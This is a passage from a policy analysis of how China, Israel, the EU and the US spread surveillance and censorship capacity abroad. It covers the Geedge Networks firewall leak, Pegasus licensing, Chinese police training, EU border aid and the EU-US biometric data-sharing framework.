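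Purchases by China's own police have done much to help its surveillance firms export. *AI-tocracy* (2023), an earlier study by the same four economists, found that local unrest in China led the authorities to buy more face recognition, and that these purchases suppressed later unrest. According to the abstract on Kao's website, the firms that won the contracts then developed more products for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. This is partly because a firm working for a city's police gets access to street camera video, which it can use to train its software. Competitors without such a contract can't easily get comparable data.

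Beijing can therefore create an export industry even if it has no strategy for exports. It also openly supports AI firms with subsidies and programmes to train and recruit specialists, so it is hard to say how much of their success abroad comes from the police contracts.

Beraja and colleagues found no sign that countries receiving more Chinese aid buy more of the technology, as one would expect if China's government were using aid to promote it. Accounting for aid left China's tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies almost unchanged, at 21.8 points. Chinese spending on construction and infrastructure abroad didn't rise with local unrest either, so the purchases in years of unrest don't look like a side effect of a general surge in Chinese business.

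These tests would not detect a discount within a sales contract. The economists say that the Chinese government may implicitly subsidise sales to autocracies, but that they can't test for this with their data. The government sometimes gives equipment away, as it did with police radios for Nepal.

The limits American firms have announced on such sales could have sent customers to China, but they can't have created China's tilt, which was there before the first of them. Three of the 23 American companies in the database have announced limits. IBM's depends on the type of regime, Microsoft excludes police departments, and Google excludes governments altogether. Microsoft's came first, in 2018. In deals made before then, China's tilt was smaller but still present, and American exports leaned, if anything, more towards strong democracies than they did later.

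Pakistan has paid for its censorship out of public funds, which suggests it needed little persuading to buy. Profit's *Amnesty unveils global tech firms that enable Pakistan's mass surveillance and censorship* (2025) cites media reports that the government diverted about 5 billion rupees ($17.8 million) to its national firewall from the Universal Service Fund, which exists to extend telephone and internet access. In early 2024 the government approved another 10 billion rupees ($35.7 million) for a digital infrastructure programme that includes monitoring. After the Canadian company Sandvine left, Pakistan rebuilt the firewall with technology from Geedge Networks of China.

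Demand seems to explain when governments buy, and why so many buy from countries other than China. Supply better explains why governments in trouble at home so often choose a Chinese seller. The economists also found a reason for that choice unrelated to repression, which is that countries with no AI investment of their own import more surveillance AI from China. The weakest explanation is that Beijing presses surveillance on reluctant governments. Nothing in the deal data supports it, although a few heavily subsidised sales to strategically important neighbours could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 1,636.

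### Inside a filtering system: Geedge Networks

A count of deals does not show what suppliers deliver or what they do afterwards, and those details are usually confidential. The leak mentioned earlier made many of them public for Geedge Networks, which has four known foreign clients. A collective called Enlace Hacktivista released the company's documents, source code and work records on 11 September 2025. InterSecLab, a research group that had already studied the files, found a contract with a fifth foreign country, which it could not identify, and work on similar systems inside China, including in Xinjiang.

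Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces Geedge to a state laboratory team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which took the name MESA (Massive Effective Stream Analysis) in 2012. The team came out of an institution founded by Fang Binxing, the computer scientist known as the "Father of the Great Firewall", China's national system of internet censorship. By 2016 MESA was carrying out large engineering projects. Geedge was founded in 2018, with Fang as chief scientist and Zheng Chao, a founding member of MESA, as chief technology officer. Many people named in MESA's own account of its history also appear in leaked records of who wrote Geedge's code.

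Internet providers have to install Geedge's equipment inside their networks. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that Frontiir, a provider in Myanmar, had Geedge hardware in its data centres. Frontiir, which had received investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain, denies any part in censorship or surveillance. Covering a whole country takes many machines. Hioe (2026) reports that in 2019 and 2020 the Taiwanese company ADLINK supplied Geedge with 1,708 network appliances, which went to Kazakhstan.

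The main product is a gateway that performs deep packet inspection. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) describes it as able to intercept encrypted connections and apply rules from a central point. A gateway intercepts a connection by keeping separate encrypted links with the user and the website, which lets it read the data passing between them. Even without intercepting the connection, it can often read the website's name, because a device usually sends that name unencrypted when it opens the connection.

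A list of the sites someone visits is less revealing than the text of their messages, but it can be revealing enough. If someone visits a banned newspaper's site every morning, the authorities can learn a good deal about them without reading their messages.

OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* reproduces InterSecLab's list of what the products can do. They can block or slow chosen services and flag unusual traffic patterns. They can track the location of mobile phones in real time, identify people who visited a particular website or used a tool to get round censorship, and give each user a reputation score based on their online behaviour. They can also infect a user's device with malware by altering traffic sent to it.

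An official can therefore look up the location of a person's phone or the names of a website's visitors. The system can also analyse all the network traffic in one area during a protest. Mobile operators have long been able to locate a phone and log its connections, but the state can now search all this together in a single product, with software to sort the results.

The list comes from the company's own material, and a function in a product manual is not proof that every client bought or switched it on. One leaked document, however, describes a working installation on a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) found that the installation's rules allowed a list of approved websites and blocked others, along with fraudulent apps and gambling sites. Some rules targeted software that the authorities associated with fraud or prostitution,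 and others intercepted downloads of Android apps.

Most governments would call parts of that list ordinary crime control. But the gateway handles a fraud site and an opposition newspaper the same way, as entries in a table, so adding the newspaper requires no new equipment or contract.

Sheffey and colleagues also extracted 6.9 million website addresses from the leak and tested which were blocked in several countries. They found 113,796 blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar, but could not test from inside Ethiopia or Kazakhstan. Their measurements show that Pakistan and Myanmar censor many sites that interested Geedge or its customers, but don't show which company's equipment did the blocking. About 94% of the blocked addresses across all test locations were missing from both standard lists that researchers use to measure censorship, so earlier studies had probably understated how much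 these governments block.

Complete blocklists are rare in the leak, because Geedge treats them as its customers' data. This suggests that the clients mostly choose their own targets, as one would expect if they wanted the system for their own purposes.

### What the supplier does after the sale

Tong and Cai describe how Geedge sends new features to foreign clients through software updates, so that a government can "inherit" functions first tested and refined in China. The system can therefore end up with different functions from those in the original contract without anyone in the recipient country debating the change.

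Geedge Networks appears to sell foreign governments the same censorship product that the Chinese government buys, rather than an imitation of it. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is the first code analysis of a core firewall component in a national censorship system. According to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, the research links Geedge's gateway to one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems.

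That gives Geedge's clients a common interest, even if they never speak to each other, because they share the cost of developing each improvement. When the Chinese authorities pay Geedge to recognise a new kind of traffic, Pakistan may get the result in an update. Money from Pakistan or Kazakhstan helps support a team that also works for Beijing.

Geedge's engineers in China continue to deal with customers' problems. The leak includes the company's internal system for tracking faults and requests, and Sheffey and colleagues think that most of the addresses they extracted came from staff discussions of customers' networks. The files include a list of virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship, under Geedge's code for Myanmar, and a 2024 file of addresses connected with one VPN in its material on Pakistan. Blocking VPNs takes constant upkeep because their addresses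 change, and a government without its own engineers has to keep buying that upkeep from the supplier.

Information also appears to flow back from the clients' networks. In MESA's code archive, Sheffey and colleagues found long lists of website names under the label E21, which InterSecLab had identified as Geedge's code for Ethiopia. One list contained 57,362 addresses that the researchers found blocked somewhere in their tests. Another has the date 20 October 2022 in its file name. The lists don't match any of the usual rankings of popular sites, and the researchers believe somebody compiled them by tapping network traffic.

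If they are right, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds a record of what people in Ethiopia look at online. A similar file seems to come from a network in Xinjiang. The files list sites but not who visited them, so they don't show that the laboratory received the browsing history of named Ethiopians. But the gateway can produce such histories, and nobody outside the two governments and the company can check where they go.

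The laboratory could clearly use the lists to improve its software, because traffic classifiers get better with more examples, and foreign networks carry languages, apps and services that Chinese networks don't. InterSecLab describes a system in which Chinese companies learn from each deployment and improve "collective capacity for digital authoritarianism worldwide". The phrase is strong for what may often be routine product development, but a censor in Kazakhstan benefits if Ethiopian traffic has made the filter more accurate, whatever anyone's ideology.

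Ethiopia's government takes a risk in return. A foreign state could use the data that helps the government watch its citizens to learn a lot about the country, including about the officials who use the same networks. The government probably accepts this risk because it sees the opposition in the capital as a more immediate and certain threat than Beijing. A recipient might be able to bargain over the risk if it had a second supplier to turn to.

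### European and American components

IJ4EU, a European fund for investigative journalism, reports that Geedge managed its software licences with a product from Thales, a French technology and defence group. Dataconomy's *China's censorship tech finds new markets abroad* (2025) explains that this product disables a subscription when it expires. It also reports that a server in Germany hosted installation packages for Geedge's tools.

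Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client. It told the journalists that the Chinese software did not need its product to function, and that it "has nothing to do with the surveillance function", according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). This is technically plausible, since a licence manager doesn't inspect traffic, but it lets the seller enforce payment from thousands of kilometres away. If the seller's product stops working when a subscription ends, a government that has come to rely on the filter will find it hard to refuse to pay.

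Hardware from Niagara Networks, an American company, has a more direct role in Pakistan's firewall. According to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*, Niagara said that it follows American export rules, does not know the end users of its products, and sells only equipment for tapping and aggregating traffic. That description understates the equipment's role, because an inspection system gets its traffic through a tap. The same equipment has innocent uses in any large network, so a manufacturer may not learn when it is used for surveillance or censorship.

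Pakistan's other main surveillance system, the Lawful Intercept Management System, is largely European. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that it taps phones and internet connections with technology from the German company Utimaco. Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates, supplied it and the monitoring centres where officials view the results. Trade records in *Shadows of control* show shipments from 2014 to 2024. Every internet provider in Pakistan has the system, and a mobile operator can't get a licence for its radio frequencies without it. Datafusion told Amnesty that it sells its monitoring centres only to law enforcement.

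That assurance may well be accurate, but it is little comfort to a journalist in Lahore whose phone the authorities are tapping. Pakistan's security services can use both a Chinese firewall and a German interception system on the same person.

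## Security aid, police training and spyware licences

Supplier states sometimes provide control technology in exchange for favours instead of money. Nepal gave China political favours, and other governments have held back migrants or, reportedly, changed their votes at the United Nations. These exchanges weaken oversight because the officials who should stop a harmful transfer work for the government that benefits from it. When a company sells cameras for profit, its government can at least act as an outside regulator.

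Privacy International's *Challenging the Drivers of Surveillance* describes how powerful states equip, train and finance foreign security forces, help companies export to them and promote laws that permit more surveillance. The group argues that these states want to outsource their campaigns against migration, terrorism and drugs. That explanation fits European border aid well, but it fits Chinese police training and Israeli spyware licences only partly, because China and Israel also want diplomatic support.

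### China's police training

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, trains many foreign officers. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz counted 138 countries that had received its training (*China's Foreign Police Training*, 2025). They call the programmes an integral part of Beijing's strategy to remake global security. Since April 2022 China has promoted that strategy as the Global Security Initiative.

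The ministry trained more than 3,000 people in over 150 courses between its 2025 police forum in the city of Lianyungang and August 2026. The courses covered criminal investigation techniques, counter-terrorism, drugs, telecom fraud and cybersecurity, according to *黄海之滨再启新程 共塑全球公共安全* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Legal Daily. Any police academy might teach these subjects, but the content of a counter-terrorism course depends on how the instructor defines terrorism. Chinese officials group terrorism with separatism and extremism as the "three evils", so such a course could deal with a peaceful campaign for independence as well as a bomb plot.

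Visiting officers also see equipment. At the 2026 forum's exhibition of police technology, Felipe Tavares Seixas of Brazil's Federal Police admired the robots, drones and AI. A senior Nicaraguan officer said that China had helped his force with logistics and equipment as well as training, which shows that training and equipment can arrive together. Both men were speaking to a Chinese state newspaper at an event in China (Global Times, *Foreign officials highlight China's growing role in global public security cooperation*, 2026), so their praise is weak evidence of the courses' quality.

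China's police agreements are the clearest evidence of what it wants in return. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) identifies 205 of them since 2006, covering 74 countries and Taiwan. Of the 170 bilateral agreements, 52 mention strengthening the partner's police and 31 mention protecting Chinese citizens, companies or projects abroad. Common measures include extradition and the return of fugitives. Four of Nepal's five agreements mention immigration, customs and border surveillance.

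Ministers sometimes state both sides of the bargain in one meeting. In September 2026 China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, told Myanmar's interior minister that China firmly supported Myanmar in maintaining domestic stability, and the interior minister promised to keep Chinese people, institutions and projects in Myanmar safe. Papua New Guinea's police minister pledged to uphold the one-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, and asked for closer police cooperation. *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会举行 王小洪出席并致辞*, a Xinhua report (董 and 朱, 2026), describes both exchanges. Neither proves that one promise was made in return for the other. Papua New Guinea has recognised Beijing since the 1970s, so its pledge required almost no change in policy.

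Hardly anyone outside the two governments can check these arrangements. More than a quarter of the agreements are "meeting minutes", none of which has been published in full. Zhuang and colleagues therefore relied largely on announcements and press reports. Their total may be too low: Chinese sources claimed more than 400 agreements with 110 countries by 2023, although that figure may include documents signed by other parts of the government. On the foreign side, interior, public security or state security ministries signed 120 of the 170 bilateral agreements. These ministries often run the police, so they negotiate the terms of help that they will later use.

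Some of the cooperation has reduced crime. Legal Daily reports that Cambodia has sent back more than 10,000 people suspected of involvement in gambling and fraud, and that reported fraud cases in China have fallen continuously since October 2025. Scammers working from compounds in Southeast Asia rob people in many countries, and China's partners against them include democracies. In 2026 Chinese, American and Emirati police closed nine fraud centres in a joint operation that led to 276 arrests. The United States has also signed eight agreements with the Chinese ministry, mostly on drugs, borders and immigration.

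The effect on surveillance is much less certain. Counts of courses and agreements do not show whether officers watch more people after training, or whom they watch. Zhuang and colleagues found that countries with Chinese police agreements also tend to receive training and high-level visits. This would happen if China had a coordinated strategy, but also if it had more dealings of every kind with its neighbours. Southeast Asian countries account for 64 of the 170 bilateral agreements.

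### European border aid in Africa

The European Union created its Emergency Trust Fund for Africa in 2015 and ran programmes through it in 26 countries. The fund was meant to reduce irregular migration to Europe and improve the EU's ability to identify migrants, as Biometric Update's *EU slaps itself on wrist for surveillance tech transfer to Africa* explains. Identification matters because countries usually take back only people they accept as citizens. If someone arrives in Italy without papers, a fingerprint register in the country of origin can establish their citizenship.

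A register also has uses at home, because people need proof of identity to vote, open a bank account or enrol a child in school, and many Africans have none. Other European-funded equipment had less to do with public services. Niger's authorities received surveillance drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies nearby mobile phones by imitating a phone mast. The equipment arrived during a crackdown on activists, according to six civil society groups that complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Libya received patrol boats and satellite communications despite allegations that its coastguard mistreated migrants.

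The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, issued in November 2022, describes how projects were approved. Commission staff wrote a short "action document" for each project, and a panel of other Commission staff reviewed it, usually in a single session. The document then went to a committee of donor governments, which could have as little as five working days to study it. African governments attended as observers. The people whose fingerprints could be taken or phone calls intercepted had no seat on the committee, and the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in their countries.

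The Ombudsman's team reviewed 20 projects and found only three action documents that identified a concrete risk to human rights and proposed a way to reduce it. Most of the sections on risk dealt with logistics, such as whether the project would finish on time. The fund's published risk register included no human rights risks.

The Commission replied that no law required it to assess the effects on rights in advance, that its reviewers considered rights anyway, and that the main responsibility lay with the African governments. It added that it could suspend funding if they committed abuses. The Ombudsman was not persuaded, because suspension comes only after the harm and appeared not to be possible for transfers of technology or know-how. The Commission had also admitted that the fund had no mandate to monitor how a country used its tools after a project ended, which is when the tools could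 do the most harm.

The Ombudsman found that the Commission could not show it had examined the risks properly. She did not decide whether Niger should have received a wiretapping centre. She suggested that each future trust fund project should have a separate assessment of its effects on human rights, with measures to reduce any harm.

Her suggestion had limited reach because the fund had stopped taking on new projects at the end of 2021. Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries* reports that she had also opened inquiries in October 2022 into similar support by Frontex, the EU's border agency, and by the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission seems to have improved its practice more than its openness. In October 2024, after an inquiry into the EU's migration agreement with Tunisia, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had carried out a risk exercise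 before signing but had not published it.

In July 2023, soldiers in Niger overthrew the government that had received the equipment. That November, they repealed the law against migrant smuggling that the EU had encouraged. Europe lost the cooperation it had paid for, but the equipment was already in Niger. Anyone assessing the project when it began could hardly have predicted the coup, but they could have considered how a less friendly government might use a wiretapping centre.

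### Pegasus licences

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. NSO sells it only to governments. At least eighteen foreign governments reportedly have it, according to Robinson's *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked the Surveillance Debate*.

Israel controls Pegasus the way it controls weapons. Under a 2007 law, a company needs one licence to market a defence product to a foreign customer and another to export it. The Defence Ministry decides on both, so it can stop a sale before negotiations begin, block a finished deal, or later decline to renew a customer's permission. Israel says it weighs "diverse considerations", including human rights. Unnamed Israeli officials have reportedly said that foreign policy interests came before human rights.

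Most of what the public knows about the diplomatic use of these licences comes from one investigation, which Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti published in the New York Times Magazine in January 2022 after a year of reporting. They describe licences as a way for Israel to win concessions:

- Mexico and Panama began voting in Israel's favour on some matters at the UN General Assembly after they received Pegasus.
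- India got Pegasus as part of a $2 billion package that included missiles, and later voted to deny a Palestinian human rights organisation observer status at a UN council, as The Tribune reports. India's government called the accusations about its use of Pegasus a "sensational attempt" to malign the country's democracy.
- Nearly every country that normalised relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords of 2020 had received Pegasus.
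- Saudi Arabia's licence stalled after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The crown prince then telephoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and Israel renewed it. In a summary of the report carried by The Jewish Independent (2022), the Saudis opened their airspace to Israeli flights in return.

Israeli officials deny any such exchange. Dozens of newspapers repeated the claims, but that isn't further evidence for them. The votes in particular could have changed for other reasons. Mexico and Panama had other dealings with Israel, and nobody can separate the effect of spyware on India from that of the missiles. Warmer relations could also have led to the spyware licences rather than resulted from them, since Israel would be unlikely to license its most powerful spyware to an enemy. The Abraham Accords involved only four Arab states, too few for a pattern among them to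 show much.

A proper test would compare the votes of countries that received licences with those of similar countries that Israel turned down, before and after each decision. This is very hard because the licences are secret. There has been little research even on whether ordinary Israeli aid affects votes. *Israel's foreign assistance and UN voting*, which concentrates on the Philippines, Chad and Ukraine, describes itself as the first article to examine this.

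The Saudi renewal is better evidence than the UN votes because it involves a specific request and concession. Israel's refusals are also evidence. Ukraine lobbied for Pegasus from at least 2019, but Israel's Defence Ministry refused because it feared Russia's reaction, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel denied Ukraine access to Pegasus spyware* (2022). Profit can't explain that refusal, so it is reasonable to conclude that foreign policy guides the licences. Whether the licences changed any country's vote remains unproven.

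NSO says it cannot monitor how customers use Pegasus, although it has ended several contracts over reported abuses. Courts in the purchasing country can sometimes act. In 2020, a court in Ghana convicted three officials over a Pegasus purchase, but for breaking procurement law and causing a financial loss rather than for threatening privacy.

NSO's customers abused Pegasus widely. In 2021 a group of news organisations obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers, concentrated in ten countries that had all been NSO customers. Amnesty International examined about seventy phones from the list and found that Pegasus had been used against more than half of them. NSO denies that the list shows its customers' targets, and the seventy phones were not a random sample, so that share can't be applied to the whole list. An NSO customer also used Pegasus, which Israel had licensed for export, to hack a dozen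 diplomats from the United States, Israel's closest ally.

### Spyware customers up to 2026

The United States effectively barred its companies from selling critical technology to NSO in November 2021, but its own agencies had earlier been interested in the company's spyware. The FBI acquired NSO's Pegasus in 2019. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Israel had forbidden NSO to let customers attack American phone numbers but approved a special version that could do so. The bureau says it bought Pegasus only to study it. But GigaLaw's *Israel Using Pegasus Spyware as Part of Its National Security Strategy*, which summarises a New York Times account, says the FBI tested NSO's tools for years with plans for domestic surveillance and decided against using them only in 2021.

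The CIA may also have given Pegasus to Djibouti, a small country on the Red Sea that has a poor human rights record and hosts a large American military base. This claim comes from The Citizen's *Pegasus Is Far Superior to Aladdins Lamp*, an opinion article that draws on the same investigation. If the account is right, the United States provided Israeli spyware as security aid, and both the Israeli and American governments had to approve of Djibouti before it could use Pegasus.

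Feldstein and Kot (2023) found that the spyware and digital forensics industry was still growing two years after the list became public. American demand has since moved to another company, Paragon Solutions, which was founded in Israel. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company in September 2024. The Biden administration suspended the contract for a review, and the Trump administration lifted the suspension in August 2025. The spyware chapter of Privacy International's October 2026 report uses ICE as its American case. Several governments have since endorsed rules on responsible use, which have to work among states that also buy spyware.

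### The case for giving such help

Defenders of security aid can point to successes. Mexico reportedly used Pegasus to help capture the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, in 2016. Police who can trace fraud money or identify a trafficker's phone protect people who have no other protection, and poor countries can rarely develop these abilities alone. But Mexico is also one of the ten countries on the leaked list, so the same government can use spyware both to catch criminals and to commit abuses.

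A second defence is that a donor that stays involved can influence how the police behave. The Commission says that its civil registry projects include a review of data protection law, that it trains the staff who will run the databases, and that it bases its legal advice on EU standards. If Europe left, another supplier might offer the database without the advice. The argument is serious, but the Commission weakened it by acknowledging that it can't require partners to adopt European-standard laws before they receive the software. A donor has most influence before delivery, because a recipient that already has the system can postpone the law.

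China can also influence standards of conduct. In a passage reproduced in the Strauss Center's *China Sells Its 'Peaceful China' Security Strategy to the World* (2025), Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that Beijing can "normalise its surveillance state as a public security good" by showcasing its tools and practices. Police chiefs who visit Lianyungang see low crime and impressive equipment, but they are less likely to meet people who were imprisoned with the help of that equipment.

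### Recipients with several suppliers

Governments other than Pakistan also take help from rival powers. The table combines the Chinese agreements that Zhuang and colleagues counted, the Pegasus customers listed in Robinson, and the projects that the European Ombudsman examined.

| Recipient | From China | From Israel or the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Geedge filtering technology, police agreements | Pegasus |
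| Hungary | First police agreement since April 2022 | Pegasus |
| Mexico | First police agreement since April 2022 | Pegasus |
| Rwanda | First police agreement since April 2022 | Pegasus |
| Egypt | New police agreement since April 2022 | Share in a regional EU trust fund project |

The table does not show that any country used both at the same time, and some of the Pegasus licences may have ended before the Chinese agreements began. Cooperation with Chinese police does not qualify a government for Israeli spyware or rule it out, and the table does not show that the two tend to go together. Counting India, at least five of the ten countries on the leaked list have signed police agreements with China. About four would be expected by chance, since China has such agreements with 74 of the world's roughly 195 countries.

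Supplier governments can share a customer because they ask for different things in return. Mexico can vote with Israel at the United Nations and sign a police agreement with China in the same year. Morocco has had the Israeli spyware Pegasus and has taken part in an EU border management project, and these relationships are compatible because stopping migrants for Europe does not offend Israel. Brazil's Federal Police have used Israeli software against drug smugglers while sending officers to China for training.

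Competition also limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose, with invented figures, that European border equipment is worth 3 to a government. If it had no alternative, the government would accept any safeguards that reduced that value by less than 3, such as a warrant requirement that prevents it from tapping its opponents' phones. Now suppose that China offers similar equipment, worth 2 after subtracting the concessions China wants. The government will now accept European equipment only if the safeguards reduce its value by less than 1. A European official who fears losing the country to China may drop the safeguards altogether, leaving residents with less protection even if China never delivers anything.

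The calculation holds only if the government needs just one of the two systems. If a Chinese camera network and a European fingerprint register do different jobs, the government can accept both, and China's offer does not reduce Europe's leverage over the register. But its police can then use both on the same person, as Pakistan's security services can, without either supplier having approved the combination.

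Rivalry between states can still reduce supply when a transfer would anger a third power. Israel refused to let Ukraine have Pegasus in order to preserve its own relations with Russia, not to protect Ukrainians from their own police. Licensing based on foreign policy can protect people from spyware, but only when protecting them also serves the supplier's interests.

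## Opening biometric databases to partner states

A government can also add to another's surveillance capacity by letting it search existing records. Since 2022 the United States has demanded such access from the 43 countries in its Visa Waiver Program, whose citizens can visit for up to 90 days without a visa. To stay in the programme, each country must sign an Enhanced Border Security Partnership, which lets the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) check travellers against that country's fingerprint records. In return, the department offers searches of its own vast biometric databases. Statewatch (2022), a civil liberties group that obtained a DHS document describing the offer, called it "effectively a sales pitch".

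The demand affects 24 of the European Union's 27 members. Agreeing to it would give their governments access to American records but also spare them a penalty, so their consent doesn't show they want the exchange for its own sake.

### From the American demand to a European proposal

The United States had applied similar pressure in 2009, when it made visa-free travel depend on agreements to exchange fingerprint and DNA data in criminal investigations. The EU asked to negotiate for all its members, but DHS refused because it expected more leverage over each country separately, according to *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement* (Propp, 2026). Propp is a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU.

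This time the EU's member governments bargained together. In 2024 they asked the European Commission to prepare a negotiating mandate, which it proposed in July 2025. Under the plan, a framework agreement would set common rules, and each country would then sign its own agreement with the United States naming the databases to be searched.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises the EU on privacy, issued an opinion on 17 September 2025. The EU had never before agreed to share personal data on a large scale for another country's border and immigration control, according to the EDPS's *Sharing of personal data with the United States* (2025). Wiewiórowski accepted border security as a legitimate aim and largely supported the approach, but he asked for a narrow scope, a specific justification for each query and access to American courts for everyone affected,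 whatever their citizenship.

The governments authorised negotiations on 16 December 2025 (Council of the EU, *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2640*, 2025), and talks began the following month. The lead negotiators had agreed on a text in principle by April and revised it in June. On 10 September 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU sign the agreement (Cuomo, *EU–US*, 2026).

The framework needs approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. On 28 September it had neither, according to the European Parliament's *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026). The American deadline for everything, including the national agreements, is 31 December 2026. Propp predicted in March that the framework might be ready by then but that the 24 national agreements probably would not. The Council had anticipated a delay and, in its decision, asked the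 United States to wait "an appropriate period of time" before assessing whether each country has signed.

### One query, from the border officer to the returned file

The leaked April text, the Council of the EU's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), sets out how a search would work. Suppose a Brazilian woman who once lived in Germany lands in Chicago, and Germany has signed an agreement covering its police records.

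The border officer needs a reason to believe the traveller's entry could pose a risk to public security or order. Doubts about her passport would be enough, as would a risk assessment based on patterns in earlier cases. She must also have some link with Germany, which her former residence there provides. While searching American records, the officer's system sends Germany a reference number and a code for the type of encounter, along with her name and date of birth, her fingerprints, or both.

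Germany has to reply in near real time. If its system finds a match, it automatically confirms it and returns identifying details such as a name and date of birth, along with a photograph if it has one. If its agreement with Washington provides for it, Germany then assesses whether the match points to a risk. It can consider factors such as criminal convictions, terrorist threats and immigration violations. This assessment also has to arrive in near real time because the woman is waiting at the border.

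The officer can now ask for the rest of her file, and this is the first stage at which the draft requires a person in Germany to check the request. In an analysis for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, Lund and Berthélémy (2026) conclude that the earlier deadlines leave little or no time for meaningful human review. Germany keeps a general right to refuse requests, but its officials can hardly use it if a computer has already replied.

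Germany also learns from the query that a particular person is at an American border or has applied to travel to the United States. It can then ask for American data about that person to check the accuracy of its own records.

Under Prüm II, the EU's own police scheme, the first automatic reply only confirms a match. An American border officer would therefore automatically receive more from Germany than a French detective does. The 2009 agreements with the United States are also narrower, because they apply to specific criminal investigations rather than the general screening of travellers.

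DHS has indicated it is interested in civil registers, police records of convictions and arrests for serious crimes, and immigration status. In Germany, the most likely target is INPOL, a police database with photographs and fingerprints of 5.4 million people. More than half of them are asylum seekers, according to *Forced border partnership* (2026).

### How often a search finds the wrong person

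One-to-many searches, whether of fingerprints or faces, produce more errors as the database grows. The false match rate, f, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. If someone who is not in a database of N records is compared with all of them, the expected number of false matches is

N × f

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

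1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nf)

The table uses an invented false match rate of one in ten million.

| Records searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5.4 million, the size of INPOL | 0.54 | 42% |
| 50 million | 5 | over 99% |

If one in ten million comparisons produces a false match, two in five searches of a database the size of Germany's would point to a stranger. Searching ten such databases at once would almost guarantee a false match. Lund and Berthélémy note that the draft does not prevent the United States from building a system that searches several countries' databases at once.

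For this reason, a false match rate per comparison is a poor guide to how a large system will perform. In its one-to-many tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead measures how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns anyone. The 39% in the table is an error rate of this kind. A buyer should ask for this error rate at the size of the actual database, and for the share of genuine matches the system misses.

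The software scores each comparison and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, so both kinds of error depend on where that threshold is set. Suppose, again with invented figures, that DHS runs 1,000 searches of a database of 5 million, and that 20 of the travellers are really in it. At a false match rate of one in ten million, the system finds 19 of the 20 but also returns false matches for about 386 of the other 980. Fewer than 5% of the travellers it flags are really in the database.

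Now suppose a stricter threshold cuts the rate to one in ten billion, but the system then finds only 17 of the 20. It would produce about one false match in every 2,000 searches. Most border agencies would probably accept three misses to avoid hundreds of wrongly flagged travellers. However, the April draft sets no maximum error rate. It requires only that national agreements ensure fingerprints are good enough for automated comparison.

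An officer can also reduce errors by using the traveller's name and date of birth to narrow the search. If only 50 records fit, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.000005 at a false match rate of one in ten million. But one of the main purposes of fingerprint searches is to catch people travelling under a false name, which requires searching every record.

The returned photograph provides another check on a fingerprint match, since a stranger with similar fingerprints will usually have a different face. That is a good reason to send the photograph, although campaigners object to doing so automatically. The check depends on the officer looking carefully and being willing to reject the computer's match.

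Each false match affects two people. The traveller may be detained because of someone else's record, and that other person's photograph and personal details go to DHS, even if they have never left Europe. A correct match can also mislead. Lund and Berthélémy warn that police databases often contain hearsay and unverified allegations, which an officer in another country would find hard to recognise.

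### The protections in the text

The negotiators still seem to disagree about how many people the agreement will cover. DHS expects to check travellers routinely, but the Commission describes the exchange as "non-systematic". The draft leaves the maximum number to the national agreements, which are to consider technical capacity, current risks and how many people travel. A country with enough technical capacity could therefore agree to a very high limit.

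The grounds for a search are also broad. The draft prohibits arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination, but its examples, which include sex, ethnic origin and religion, omit political opinions. DHS already profiles all travellers with a system that draws on police records, airline data, commercial data brokers and social media. Lund and Berthélémy fear that DHS could choose people to search because they had attended a protest or criticised the American government. The negotiators later raised the threshold from a "genuine" to a "serious and genuine" risk, which makes such searches harder to justify, but a risk to "public order" is still a vague test.

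The Council's mandate allowed border authorities to use the data later against irregular migration, serious crime and terrorism, but only when necessary, in the context of border control and if a national agreement authorised it. The April draft is looser because it treats use in criminal investigations as compatible with the original purpose and does not require the crime to be serious.

The reciprocity clause protects some people. Both sides are supposed to exchange similar amounts and types of information. If the United States cannot share data on Americans as a group, the Europeans may withhold data on all EU citizens, and vice versa. Human rights treaties don't allow for this kind of retaliation. But the clause doesn't cover the Brazilian woman in Chicago. Neither negotiating side represents her, and she gets no visa-free travel in exchange for her data.

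The rule on automated decisions generally bars computers from making seriously harmful decisions on their own, but it has a large exception. A party can allow such decisions under its own law if it provides safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. A traveller who doesn't know that a computer made the decision is unlikely to ask for human intervention.

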